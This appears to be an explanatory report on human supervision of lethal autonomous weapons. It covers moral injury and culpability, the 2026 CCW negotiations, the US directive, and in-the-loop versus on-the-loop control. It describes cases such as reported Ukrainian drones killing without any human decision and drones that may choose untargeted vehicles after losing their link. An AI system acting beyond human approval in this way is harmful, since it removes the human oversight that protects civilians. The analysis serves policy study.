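# Human supervision of lethal autonomous weapons and the moral burden on soldiers

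## Autonomous weapons and the burden soldiers may be spared

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This definition is close to the one in a directive the US Department of Defense first issued in 2012. It depends on what the weapon can do, so fairly simple machines qualify. Examples include a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself and a loitering munition that circles over an area until its sensors pick up an enemy radar, then dives on it. A remotely piloted aircraft such as the American Reaper does not qualify, however advanced its electronics, because a crew chooses its targets and releases its missiles.

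A weapon can count as autonomous even if an operator can stop it. The American directive expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, and diplomats at the United Nations have also defined autonomous weapons by what they are able to do. A Group of Governmental Experts has worked on the subject for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In its December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the group described a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". It added that such a system still counts if an operator has set the parameters of the target. According to a United Nations transcript, the experts understood the final wording of September 2026 to cover a weapon that chooses for itself among the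 members of a class, such as tanks. They treated a particular formation that the attacking personnel had identified themselves as a different case.

Some philosophers and officers argue that autonomous weapons would reduce the guilt and psychological harm suffered by the soldiers who use them. They reason that when a soldier moves from approving each attack (human in the loop) to watching the weapon with the power to stop it (human on the loop), the machine does the killing. The philosopher Erich Riesen goes further, arguing that this gives states a duty towards their own troops.

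### The steps of an attack

Suppose a brigade wants to stop armoured vehicles from coming up a road behind the enemy's line. A person or a machine has to find the vehicles, identify them, decide to attack, fire, and assess the result. Military manuals divide the sequence into more steps, but these five are enough to show which ones machines have already taken over.

Finding an object means noticing that something is there. Radars, cameras and microphones have done much of this for decades, and software now scans hours of video and flags anything that moves. Identifying the object means working out what it is. Image-recognition software can label a shape as a tank or a lorry, and a radar-seeking munition compares the signal it receives with a stored library of signals. Both recognise a class of object. It is much harder to tell whether the lorry carries shells or civilians, or whether the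 tank's crew is trying to surrender, because the image often doesn't show this.

The decision to attack is the contested step. The law of war requires an attacker to judge that the target is a military one, that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the military advantage, and that the attacker has taken feasible precautions. With an autonomous weapon, nobody makes these judgments about the individual target at the moment of attack. The weapon compares its sensor data with a target profile, within limits of place and time that people set beforehand, and attacks if the match is close enough. One can call this a decision by the machine, or one can say that people decided earlier and with less information. Much of the argument about guilt depends on which description is right.

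Machines have long done the firing, meaning releasing a weapon and steering it onto its target. In 1943 the German navy fielded torpedoes that turned towards the noise of a ship's propellers. Assessing an attack means checking what it did and whether it needs repeating. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, performs all five steps against incoming missiles, including checking whether the missile is still coming. In attacks on vehicles and people, the assessment is more often made by a person who watches a video feed and sees the bodies, so automating the firing does not by itself spare anyone the sight of its effects.

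### PTSD, moral injury and culpability

"Burden" can mean at least three things in this debate, and writers slide between them easily.

Under the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual (2013), a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. The person must then have four kinds of symptoms for more than a month: intrusive memories such as flashbacks, avoidance of reminders of the event, more negative moods and beliefs, and constant alertness. Seeing the event only on a screen counts as exposure only if the person watches as part of their work, as drone crews do. The diagnosis does not depend on whether anyone did wrong.

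Moral injury, by contrast, starts from a wrong, or what the sufferer takes to be one. The usual definition comes from *Moral Injury and Moral Repair in War Veterans* (2009), by the clinical psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues, which describes the lasting harm that can come from committing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that "transgress deeply held moral beliefs and expectations". The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who had treated American veterans of the Vietnam War and brought the term into use, defined it more narrowly in *Moral Injury* (2014), requiring a betrayal of what is right, by someone who holds legitimate authority, in a high-stakes situation. Shay's definition therefore typically applies to soldiers let down by a commander, while Litz's often applies to soldiers who have violated their own standards.

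Neither definition requires the sufferer to have pulled a trigger. A supervisor who sees a machine pick the wrong target and reaches the stop button too late has both failed to prevent a killing and witnessed it, and Litz and colleagues' definition covers both. If the supervisor's commander knew that the machine was unreliable and deployed it anyway, Shay's definition may fit as well. Moving a soldier from approval to supervision therefore changes how moral injury could arise. Whether it makes the injury rarer or milder is an empirical question.

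Culpability means deserving blame for a wrong. It normally requires that the person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Clinicians can use a questionnaire to measure distress but not culpability, which is a moral status rather than a state of mind. People can be to blame and feel nothing, or be deeply distressed by something that was not their fault.

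A hypothetical case shows how PTSD, moral injury and culpability differ. A strike on a command post also kills a family in the cellar, and an hour later enemy rockets hit the base that launched it. A guard who was nowhere near the strike but nearly died in the rocket attack has flashbacks for years. The guard has PTSD, but did nothing wrong and does not believe otherwise. The drone operator made every check that anyone could reasonably ask for, and nothing in the video showed the family. The operator has no flashbacks and sleeps normally, but comes to believe that no decent person could have fired, and withdraws from friends and children. The operator has a moral injury but is not culpable. The intelligence officer is culpable for leaving a report of civilians in the building unopened because the shift was nearly over, but is not troubled by it.

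PTSD and moral injury often occur together in soldiers. The diagnostic manual lists persistent guilt and shame among the possible symptoms of PTSD, which makes it hard for researchers to separate the two. Supervising autonomous weapons could still relieve soldiers of one burden but not another. It might reduce flashbacks without changing who is to blame. It might also ease feelings of guilt in people who ought to have them, which would not clearly be a benefit.

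### Why armed forces move from approval to supervision

Armed forces are moving towards supervision mainly for military reasons, the oldest of which is speed, rather than to relieve soldiers. The curve of the earth hides a missile skimming the sea at a height of five metres from a radar mounted twenty metres up until the missile is roughly 28 kilometres away. At twice the speed of sound, it covers that distance in about forty seconds. The ship's crew has to notice it, recognise it and fire early enough for the defence to work, and a request for approval can use up most of that time. This reasoning is strong for defence against missiles, which have nobody on board, but weaker for an attack on a parked lorry or a group of soldiers, where a delay of a few seconds often matters little.

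A large number of targets can also make it impractical for one person to approve each one. If an operator needs twenty seconds to look at a target and approve it, sixty targets take twenty minutes, which is too slow when an attacker sends sixty cheap drones at once. A force can add operators, or let each operator watch several weapons and step in only when something looks wrong.

A third pressure comes from jamming. A weapon that waits for approval needs a working radio link to carry its pictures to the operator and the operator's answer back. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in *Meatgrinder* (2023) that Ukraine was losing some 10,000 drones a month, and described Russian electronic warfare as a major cause. A drone that can finish the attack alone is more useful when links are jammed, and both sides in Ukraine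 have worked on such drones. But jamming is an awkward argument for supervised weapons because it blocks stop commands as well as approvals, so a weapon built to work through it may be one that nobody can call back. Some units instead fly drones on a long fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect and which keeps the operator in control until the end of the attack.

A shortage of people is another military reason for autonomy. A remotely piloted aircraft that stays up day and night needs several crews working in shifts, as well as analysts to watch the video. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that the Air Force had too few drone pilots and that long hours were wearing down the ones it had. An army short of infantry has the same problem, since a soldier operating a single drone is unavailable for other work. Reducing the number of operators needed could also relieve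 overworked crews, though a commander may instead give each remaining operator more machines to watch.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of war applies to them, but states disagree about whether it is enough. The 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) considered the question at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of talks.

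The Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report for delegates at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The experts had agreed on a definition, the application of the law of war, a requirement of human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility. They had left open whether these points should become law. The summary covered compliance and accountability but not how the work affects operators.

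In an August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the draft definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. Later that month, it joined the United Nations in a public appeal for bans and restrictions, warning that "the risks have intensified" (Keaten, 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, Associated Press).

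The largest camp wanted binding rules. Its leaders, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, asked for a new protocol to the convention, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria had complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and far-reaching changes to the experts' text, but it still wanted negotiations based on what remained.

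The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing law was enough. Russia's delegate had told the preparatory meeting that no convincing arguments existed for additional restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could even help in complying with humanitarian law. The delegate called human control important but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. On that view, a state could count a supervisor with a stop button as sufficient control, and no outside body could contradict it. China and Britain were more guarded in September. Both welcomed the experts' report and asked for a further mandate that others could accept.

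Since the convention works by consensus, any opponent could block a treaty mandate. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and delegates argued through the last night over a few words, as Reuters reported in The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Some countries refused one of those words, "negotiate", conference president Julien Thöni told the news agency AFP, and the states settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

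The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and are then to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Thöni expects the work to clarify which weapons the law of war already allows states to forbid and which they should only regulate. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

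Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the convention, where no single government could hold up the rest. The treaties against anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) are precedents, since governments negotiated both outside the CCW. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty.

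## In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

The experts in Geneva agreed that people must exercise judgment and control over autonomous weapons, which leaves open what the person has to do. Three terms describe the person's possible roles, all referring to the loop of sensing, deciding and acting that engineers draw when they design a control system. With a human in the loop, no attack happens unless a person approves that target. With a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop individual attacks once the weapon is active.

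The US Air Force was already using these terms in a 2009 plan for its unmanned aircraft, which forecast that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions. Campaigners adopted the three-way division in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The report defines in-the-loop robots as those that can "select targets and deliver force only with a human command", so a machine may find and propose a target as long as a person gives the order. On-the-loop robots select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override them.

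Supervision can also be nominal. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) uses "fully autonomous weapons" to cover both weapons with nobody in or on the loop and weapons whose supervisor has so little scope to act that that person is effectively out of the loop. The form of control therefore depends partly on circumstances. Someone with a stop button may be able to supervise a gun properly when one target appears each minute, but not when one appears each second.

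### What happens when nobody acts

The main difference between being in the loop and being on it is what happens when the operator doesn't respond. A weapon with an operator in the loop attacks only if the operator approves, whereas a weapon with an operator on the loop attacks unless the operator overrides it. This holds whatever the reason for the silence. The operator may agree with the machine, still be thinking, be looking at another screen, or have lost the radio link to jamming. The same sensors, software and warhead can work either way, depending on a setting.

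Suppose armed drones are watching a stretch of road. Over sixty seconds, twenty vehicles come into view and then disappear behind trees, and the software marks all twenty as targets. The one person supervising the drones needs ten seconds to judge each vehicle, so that person can judge only six. If the drones need approval to attack, they attack at most six vehicles. If they attack unless the person overrides them, they attack fourteen vehicles that nobody has judged.

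The harm each arrangement causes depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose that fifteen of the vehicles are military and five are civilian, that the six the operator looks at include one civilian vehicle, and that the operator never makes a mistake.

| | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Military vehicles that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval required | 5 | 0 | 10 |
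| Override only | 15 | 4 | 0 |

The default determines which kind of error occurs when time runs out. Requiring approval lets ten military vehicles through, while relying on override kills the people in four civilian ones. On a road used by civilians, most people would accept letting the military vehicles escape. If the twenty objects were missiles flying at a ship, requiring approval would leave at least fourteen of them unopposed, and the crew might well prefer to risk a mistaken shot.

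With six vehicles instead of twenty, an attentive operator would produce the same result under either rule. The results differ when targets arrive faster than a person can judge them, when the person's attention lapses, or when the link fails. How well real supervisors judge under pressure is discussed later.

A pause before each attack may not give the operator enough time. If the vehicles stayed in view, one arriving every three seconds and each taking ten seconds to judge, a queue would build up. The drones would have to hold their fire on the last vehicle for nearly two and a half minutes before the operator reached it. That may be fine for lorries on a road, but a ship under missile attack can't wait that long. A force could also assign four people to the task, but it would then lose much of the staff saving that made supervision attractive.

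The example also assumes that each vehicle needs its own judgment. If all twenty belong to a single column that the operator has already identified as hostile, one ten-second approval might cover them all, with a human still in the loop. Whether that is legitimate depends on how large a "target" may be, and the US Department of Defense has written a rule about it.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive, describes the January 2023 version as its first major update. The definitions in that version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), omit the loop terms and classify weapons by who selects the target.

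A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This roughly corresponds to having a human in the loop. Like the Geneva experts, the directive counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific group, but not a general class such as every tank of a certain model. So an operator may approve an attack on a column of tanks on the road with one decision, but a weapon ordered to attack any tank that comes along is autonomous.

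A semi-autonomous weapon may detect and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the munition, provided that the operator decides which targets to engage. The operator may therefore do little more than approve a list. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the department should treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system and update its definition to match. The argument has some merit, because an operator who sees only the targets the software presents approves a target without selecting it the way a sniper does.

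The directive counts operator-supervised weapons, which have a human on the loop, as autonomous. The department requires that their operators be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This standard concerns total damage and doesn't promise that a person can prevent each mistaken attack. If a weapon hit one wrong vehicle and the supervisor then shut it down, the department could still say that supervision had worked as designed.

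The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, including ones that attack people. It requires most of them to pass a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from the review if they defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks and select only materiel (equipment) as targets. The Department of Defense's 2012 text expressed the same restriction by allowing supervised weapons to defend such places "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Under either wording, these weapons can still kill people, because an attacking aircraft counts as equipment but may have a crew inside.

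The review seems to have been little used for years. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed to undergo it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023 a senior official told DefenseScoop that the process had started, but gave no details because they were classified.

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. Officials sometimes fail to distinguish between the two. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the department as maintaining that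 under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is true only if being in the loop means that someone, at some point, decided to use the weapon, which would also be true of a landmine. If it means that a person approves each target, the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon contradicts the statement.

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on artificial intelligence in national security that gave the Pentagon ninety days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a rapid update might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing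 categories instead of replacing them. The ninety days ended on 3 September. The definitions above come from the 2023 text, which was still the current policy in mid-August. If the Pentagon has since issued a new version, the boundaries between the categories may have changed.

### Miller's three kinds of supervision

"On the loop" covers very different situations, which the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) has tried to separate. In Miller's account, people first decide the weapon's purpose, such as attacking enemy combatants in a certain area. During the mission, the machine selects particular targets within those limits and, after a delay, attacks them automatically unless someone overrides it. An analyst may reject the machine's choice of target, or an operator may stop the weapon from firing, and a commander may be able to do either.

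Miller also says that an override must let the operator shut the weapon down, and take over from it if it malfunctions, even though the weapon fights much less well under human control. Shutting it down must also leave the force no worse off than if nobody had switched it on. This last condition can be hard to meet, because a commander who relies on an automatic defence may have sent other defences elsewhere, and shutting the machine down in the middle of an attack does not bring them back.

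The three kinds of on-the-loop weapon share all of this and differ in whether anyone can practicably use the override.

In the most favourable kind of case, the analyst, the commander and the operator have enough time and information to make "morally informed, reasonably reliable judgements" about whether to stop each attack. Attacks on six vehicles in sixty seconds would fit this description.

In another kind of case, there are too many attackers for a person to judge each one. Miller's example is a prolonged engagement with a large number of crewed enemy fighter aircraft, where no civilians are present and only the machine can select and fire quickly enough. People can still stop the whole process just before it starts or at any time while it runs. Miller holds that they are then not morally required to judge each attacker separately. The operator can be responsible for failing to stop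 the process when the procedures call for it. But the aircraft may turn out to belong to an ally, and the machine may then shoot down several before anyone notices.

In the remaining kind of case there is a single attacker, but events move too fast for anyone to make a reliable judgment, even though someone could physically press the button. That judgment is morally required because the strike will probably harm civilians nearby. But if the machine has correctly identified the attacker, which Miller considers unlikely, failing to destroy the attacker would result in a massive number of civilian deaths. Miller calls this an acute dilemma and thinks using the weapon could still be justified in some settings. The commanders who decided to deploy it would then be jointly responsible for what followed.

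This last kind is hard to fit into Miller's account, which assumes that out-of-the-loop weapons are unacceptable yet allows a weapon whose supervisor has no time to form a view. Human Rights Watch would probably call such a weapon effectively out of the loop. One could reply that a working stop button still matters because it lets someone shut down a weapon that has started making mistakes. This is a good reply when there are many attacks, since stopping the weapon after the third prevents the fourth. It is much weaker in Miller's case, where there is only one attack and the mistake is complete before anyone can react.

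A single weapon may also be in all three situations in one afternoon, as traffic on the road increases and decreases. Miller separates autonomy in a weapon's design from autonomy in its use, and the three kinds mostly concern use. To promise meaningful human control over a supervised weapon, a government would have to specify how many targets the weapon may encounter at once, and how quickly.

Miller and the Pentagon define "autonomous" differently. Miller counts only out-of-the-loop weapons as autonomous in the strict sense, although the article also refers to on-the-loop autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous too. Two people who both want to prohibit autonomous weapons may therefore disagree about whether to prohibit the gun on a warship.

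### Aegis and the Harpy

Aegis is the US Navy's system for connecting a warship's radar, computers and missile launchers. Its crew can run it in several modes. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes an automatic mode, Auto-Special, in which the system fires by itself at anything that meets criteria the crew has loaded, such as a certain speed, height and direction. In the other modes, a person has to act before the ship fires a missile. The same ship can therefore have a human in the loop or on the loop, depending on the mode.

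In the automatic mode, the captain and crew choose the targeting criteria and decide when to switch the mode on, and the computer chooses which object to shoot at. The crew's last chance to intervene is just before launch, when they can turn a switch that physically prevents the ship's missiles from firing. Whether they can judge a target before then depends on the incoming attack. If the radar picks up a lone missile forty seconds away, someone has time to look and decide. If sixty missiles come at once, the crew can in practice only let the system run or turn it off. If the radar first detects a missile a few seconds from the hull, the crew may not have time to form a judgment.

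The Harpy is harder to classify. It is an Israeli loitering munition of the radar-seeking type described earlier, and it can search for up to about two and a half hours. The people who launch it choose the area and the kinds of radar to attack, but the weapon selects the individual radar, which may not be switched on at launch. Nobody approves or vetoes that selection, so the last chance to stop the weapon is before launch. This makes it an out-of-the-loop weapon, and Miller's position, taken literally, would forbid it.

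The American HARM, a missile fired from aircraft, also homes on radar signals, and the crew cannot call it back. But they typically fire it at a radar they have already detected, and it flies for only a few minutes. The directive counts "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will encounter only the targets they selected. So a weapon can have a human in the loop even if, like a bullet, it cannot be stopped once fired.

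The loop terms conflate who chose the target with how late a person could still have prevented the attack, though the two can vary separately. HARM and the Harpy differ in the first but not the second. Neither measures how dangerous a weapon is. A Harpy searching for air-defence radars in an empty desert might threaten fewer civilians than a supervised drone over a crowded town.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

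Many of the drones that Ukraine and Russia have developed to resist jamming divide the work between pilot and software more simply. The pilot flies the drone by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then steers the drone towards the vehicle, even if jamming breaks the link during the final approach. While the link holds, the pilot can usually still turn the drone away. If it breaks, the pilot has still chosen the target but can no longer stop the drone.

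This is a human in the loop, and the directive would call the drone semi-autonomous. A problem arises if the software loses the vehicle behind a tree. The drone might fly on and crash, or it might look for something similar. If it picks up another lorry on its own, it has selected a target that no person chose. The difference between a drone that does this and one that doesn't may be a few lines of code that control what it does after losing sight of the vehicle. In 2012 the Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, after losing communications, they would not select targets that an operator had not already selected.

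A test near Chasiv Yar, a contested town in eastern Ukraine, reportedly took humans out of the loop on purpose. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes the claim, which became public on 10 June 2026. According to the claim, in mid-2024 ten Ukrainian drones switched into what their developers called "Terminator mode", cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software, and killed Russian soldiers without any person taking part in the final decision.

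If that is right, people chose the drones, the place and the moment to switch modes, and the software chose whom to kill. No one could stop an attack after the link went down, which happened before the drones had found the soldiers they would attack. This is a clear case of a human out of the loop. Miller finds it hard to see why anyone would build such a weapon when they could build one with an override. One possible reason is that an override needs a radio link, and an enemy can jam the link or use its signals to find the operator.

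However, the claim comes only from the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Small Wars Journal says the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. That is open to dispute, because Miller cites a 2021 United Nations report about a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone that attacked fighters in Libya in 2020. The UN report described a weapon programmed to attack without a data link, but did not make clear whether the drone was operating that way during the attack.

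In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine. It is impossible to tell from the deaths alone who chose the target. If a pilot steered the drone by video until it struck, a person chose the victims or something near them, and the pilot could have turned it away until the last seconds. If a pilot marked a target and the software homed in on it, the pilot still chose the target, but the last chance to stop the attack may have passed when the drone lost its link to the pilot. If the drone was searching by itself, people chose only the area and the kind of target, and their last chance to stop it may have been at launch. This third case is technically possible. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that one Russian model, the V2U, could search for and select targets without a pilot.

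Finding a powerful computer in the wreckage would not show whether the drone selected its own target, since similar hardware can either search for targets or track one that a pilot has marked. Investigators would need the software, its settings, or a record of what the drone transmitted. Weapons that work with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video recordings, according to Small Wars Journal. Even the person who launched such a drone may be unable to find out what target it selected, or why.

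## What people decide before the machine fires

An autonomous weapon selects its targets within limits that people set beforehand. A commander decides where and when it may operate, what class of object it may attack, how much harm to civilians is acceptable, and under what conditions it must break off.

### Setting the limits

People can only choose a class of target that the weapon's sensors can recognise. Wood (2026) gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that combines radar with microphones and ground-vibration sensors. It may reliably tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm machine. The commander can require a match from every sensor before an attack, or switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where even a tank causes little vibration. The commander can also load a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must not attack.

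Limits on where and when a weapon operates can make up for its sensors' mistakes. A weapon that confuses tanks with bulldozers is a poor choice near a building site, but may be acceptable in farmland at night, when nobody is ploughing. Hardware imposes limits too. A drone carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away.

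The limit on civilian harm is the hardest to write down, because no sensor measures whether harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. Miller argues that programmers can only give a machine non-moral stand-ins for moral rules, such as an instruction to shoot only at two-legged figures that carry weapons, wear light blue uniforms and have no other two-legged figures close by. A wounded soldier lying on a rifle might still fit that description. A commander can set a minimum distance from houses or a maximum number of bystanders, but choosing the number is a moral judgment, and the commander can choose badly. In Miller's view, Israel's AI-enabled targeting in Gaza seemed to follow a crude numerical version of proportionality that put tens of civilians at extreme risk for each fighter targeted.

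People may set the weapon to abort if it loses its radio link, if the target is a poor match for the profile, or if the permitted period ends. They also have to decide what it does after aborting, such as flying home or crashing into empty ground.

### Analyst, operator and commander

Target selection can happen before a mission or during it. Miller points out that the United States selected Osama bin Laden as a target before the raid on his house, but somebody still had to recognise him during it. A commander may likewise decide in advance to attack all enemy combatants in an area without yet knowing whether a particular person there is one. An autonomous weapon takes over the selection made during the mission.

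Miller divides the human work during a mission among three roles. The analyst identifies an object, the commander accepts the analyst's finding and gives the order, and the operator fires the weapon or stops it. Suppose a soldier reports a man digging, apparently to bury a bomb. A drone sends close-up video, the analysts conclude that he is laying a bomb, the commander orders an attack and the operator fires. Miller regards this as a joint action, since everyone shares the aim of killing the man if, and only if, they know he is laying a bomb. They are all morally responsible for his death, even if only the commander is accountable under the army's rules.

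Dividing the work also gives several people a chance to notice a mistake. Miller expects analysts to reach their own conclusions instead of relying on the software, and operators not to fire if the attack would be unlawful. When a machine can identify a target and attack it without them, the mission can go ahead without anyone making these checks.

### One mission under both arrangements

Suppose a brigade sends six armed drones to stop tanks on a valley road. The commander consults a lawyer and sets the same limits for both arrangements. The drones may attack tanks on a four-kilometre stretch of the road between one and three in the morning, but not within 100 metres of a building or a person on foot. A drone that loses its link must crash into a marsh. The commander accepts some remaining risk to civilians because the tanks could otherwise reach the front by dawn and break up the brigade's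 attack.

At 1:20 the software matches a vehicle to the tank profile. With a human in the loop, the drone keeps circling and sends pictures. The analyst concludes that the vehicle is a tank, the commander orders the attack, and the operator releases the drone, which steers itself onto the target. With a human on the loop, the software selects the tank and starts a thirty-second countdown. The analyst sees the same pictures and raises no objection, the commander says nothing, and the operator does not press the stop button. The tank's crew die either way, but in the first case all three people acted to bring that about, while in the second they let it happen after setting it up earlier.

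At 1:50 the software matches another vehicle, which is really an excavator clearing a landslide. With a human in the loop, the analyst recognises the digging arm and rejects the target, and the commander doesn't need to hear about it. With a human on the loop, the drone will kill the driver unless the analyst recognises the arm and rejects the target within thirty seconds.

At 2:15 a patrol reports that a bridge further along the road has collapsed, so the tanks cannot reach the front by dawn. The drones' sensor data has not changed. With a human in the loop, the commander has to decide about the next tank anyway, and can ask whether destroying it is still worth the risk to civilians. With a human on the loop, the commander has to realise that the news affects the drones and get the operator to call them off before the next countdown ends, or the drones will keep hunting until three.

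### Will-extending and will-offloading systems

Wood argues that limits set before launch can amount to real control, even over a weapon that nobody can call back. Wood relies on Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks people need to be in the policy loop. Soldiers already control many weapons this way. A grenade cannot tell a fighter from a child, so the person who throws it into a building has to consider beforehand who may be inside. A rule requiring direct control over each individual attack would also forbid many automatic missile defences, and perhaps munitions that release several warheads at separate targets.

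A system is "will-extending" if its users understand it well enough to carry out their own purposes with it responsibly and reliably. If a soldier wants every armoured vehicle in a certain map square destroyed and sends a suitable weapon to do it, each of those attacks carries out the soldier's intention. A "will-offloading" system leads its users to hand over the judgment itself. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets to people. The recommendation arrives before they have formed a view, affects how they see the evidence, and may seem more trustworthy than their own opinion. People who defer to it become "meat-robots pressing buttons". Wood grants that good design and training can prevent this. But the argument implies that an analyst who approves every target on the screen may have less control than a commander who planned carefully and then launched a weapon with no stop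 button.

Wood holds that when a weapon extends people's will, all the outcomes it brings about remain their doing. If so, it is harder to claim that autonomous weapons spare soldiers guilt, because the killing is still the commander's doing. It may no longer be the operator's, but the commander then has more to answer for. Someone defending supervised weapons can't easily claim both that people are fully in control and that the machine does the killing instead of them.

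Wood assumes that commanders act in good faith and know their weapons' weaknesses, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. The paper is meant only to answer the charge that nobody controls autonomous weapons, not to argue for using them. Its idea of control is also rather undemanding. According to Wood, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air has meaningful control over the rifle and is using it criminally. The shooter remains responsible, but this kind of control doesn't protect the people the bullets hit.

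### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a formal way to think through decisions beforehand, called an advance control directive. It is modeled on the medical advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. The control directive would cover periods when people cannot usefully direct a machine because it acts too fast, so little happens that their attention drifts, or there are too many machines to follow.

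The commander would first rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers. They would slow the simulation down for fast operations, such as defence against a cyberattack, and speed it up for slow ones, such as a long underwater patrol, so that they could consider each decision at a comfortable pace. They would then write a directive setting out what the machine may do and what should trigger it. The directive would describe the machine's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the authorised missions, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also name who is responsible for each function and specify what records the machine must keep. During the mission, the machine would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, and it would deliver its records to the commander once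 communications resumed.

This would probably be better than a hurried briefing. In the valley example, someone at a rehearsal might have asked what to do if the bridge collapsed, and the commander could have assigned a person to watch for news of a collapse and call off the drones. But a directive can cover only events that somebody thought of, and a written abort condition works only if the machine can detect the event or receive a message about it.

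Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Advance care directives have had some successes, but there is a good deal of evidence that they do not lead to the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and earlier conversations rarely covered what happens. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions and that it will not change its decisions. This makes the machine more predictable, but the war around it remains unpredictable. Commanders also accept risks on behalf of strangers, while patients accept them mainly for themselves.

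Devitt expects that having time to plan will relieve commanders of some of the burden of deciding in the moment, but also sees great potential for moral injury if the machine then causes harm they did not intend. A commander who spent days preparing a directive can't blame a bad result on having had only ten seconds to think.

### When circumstances change after launch

Deciding early gives people more time to think but less information. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, describe this trade-off in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023). They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping some control during the mission for last-minute corrections. How much people settle beforehand depends on how precise their instructions are. A guided torpedo sent at a particular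 ship carries out a decision that people have already made. A mine set to explode when it detects the sound of a certain type of ship has less exact instructions, and an unmanned vessel told to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat has very loose ones.

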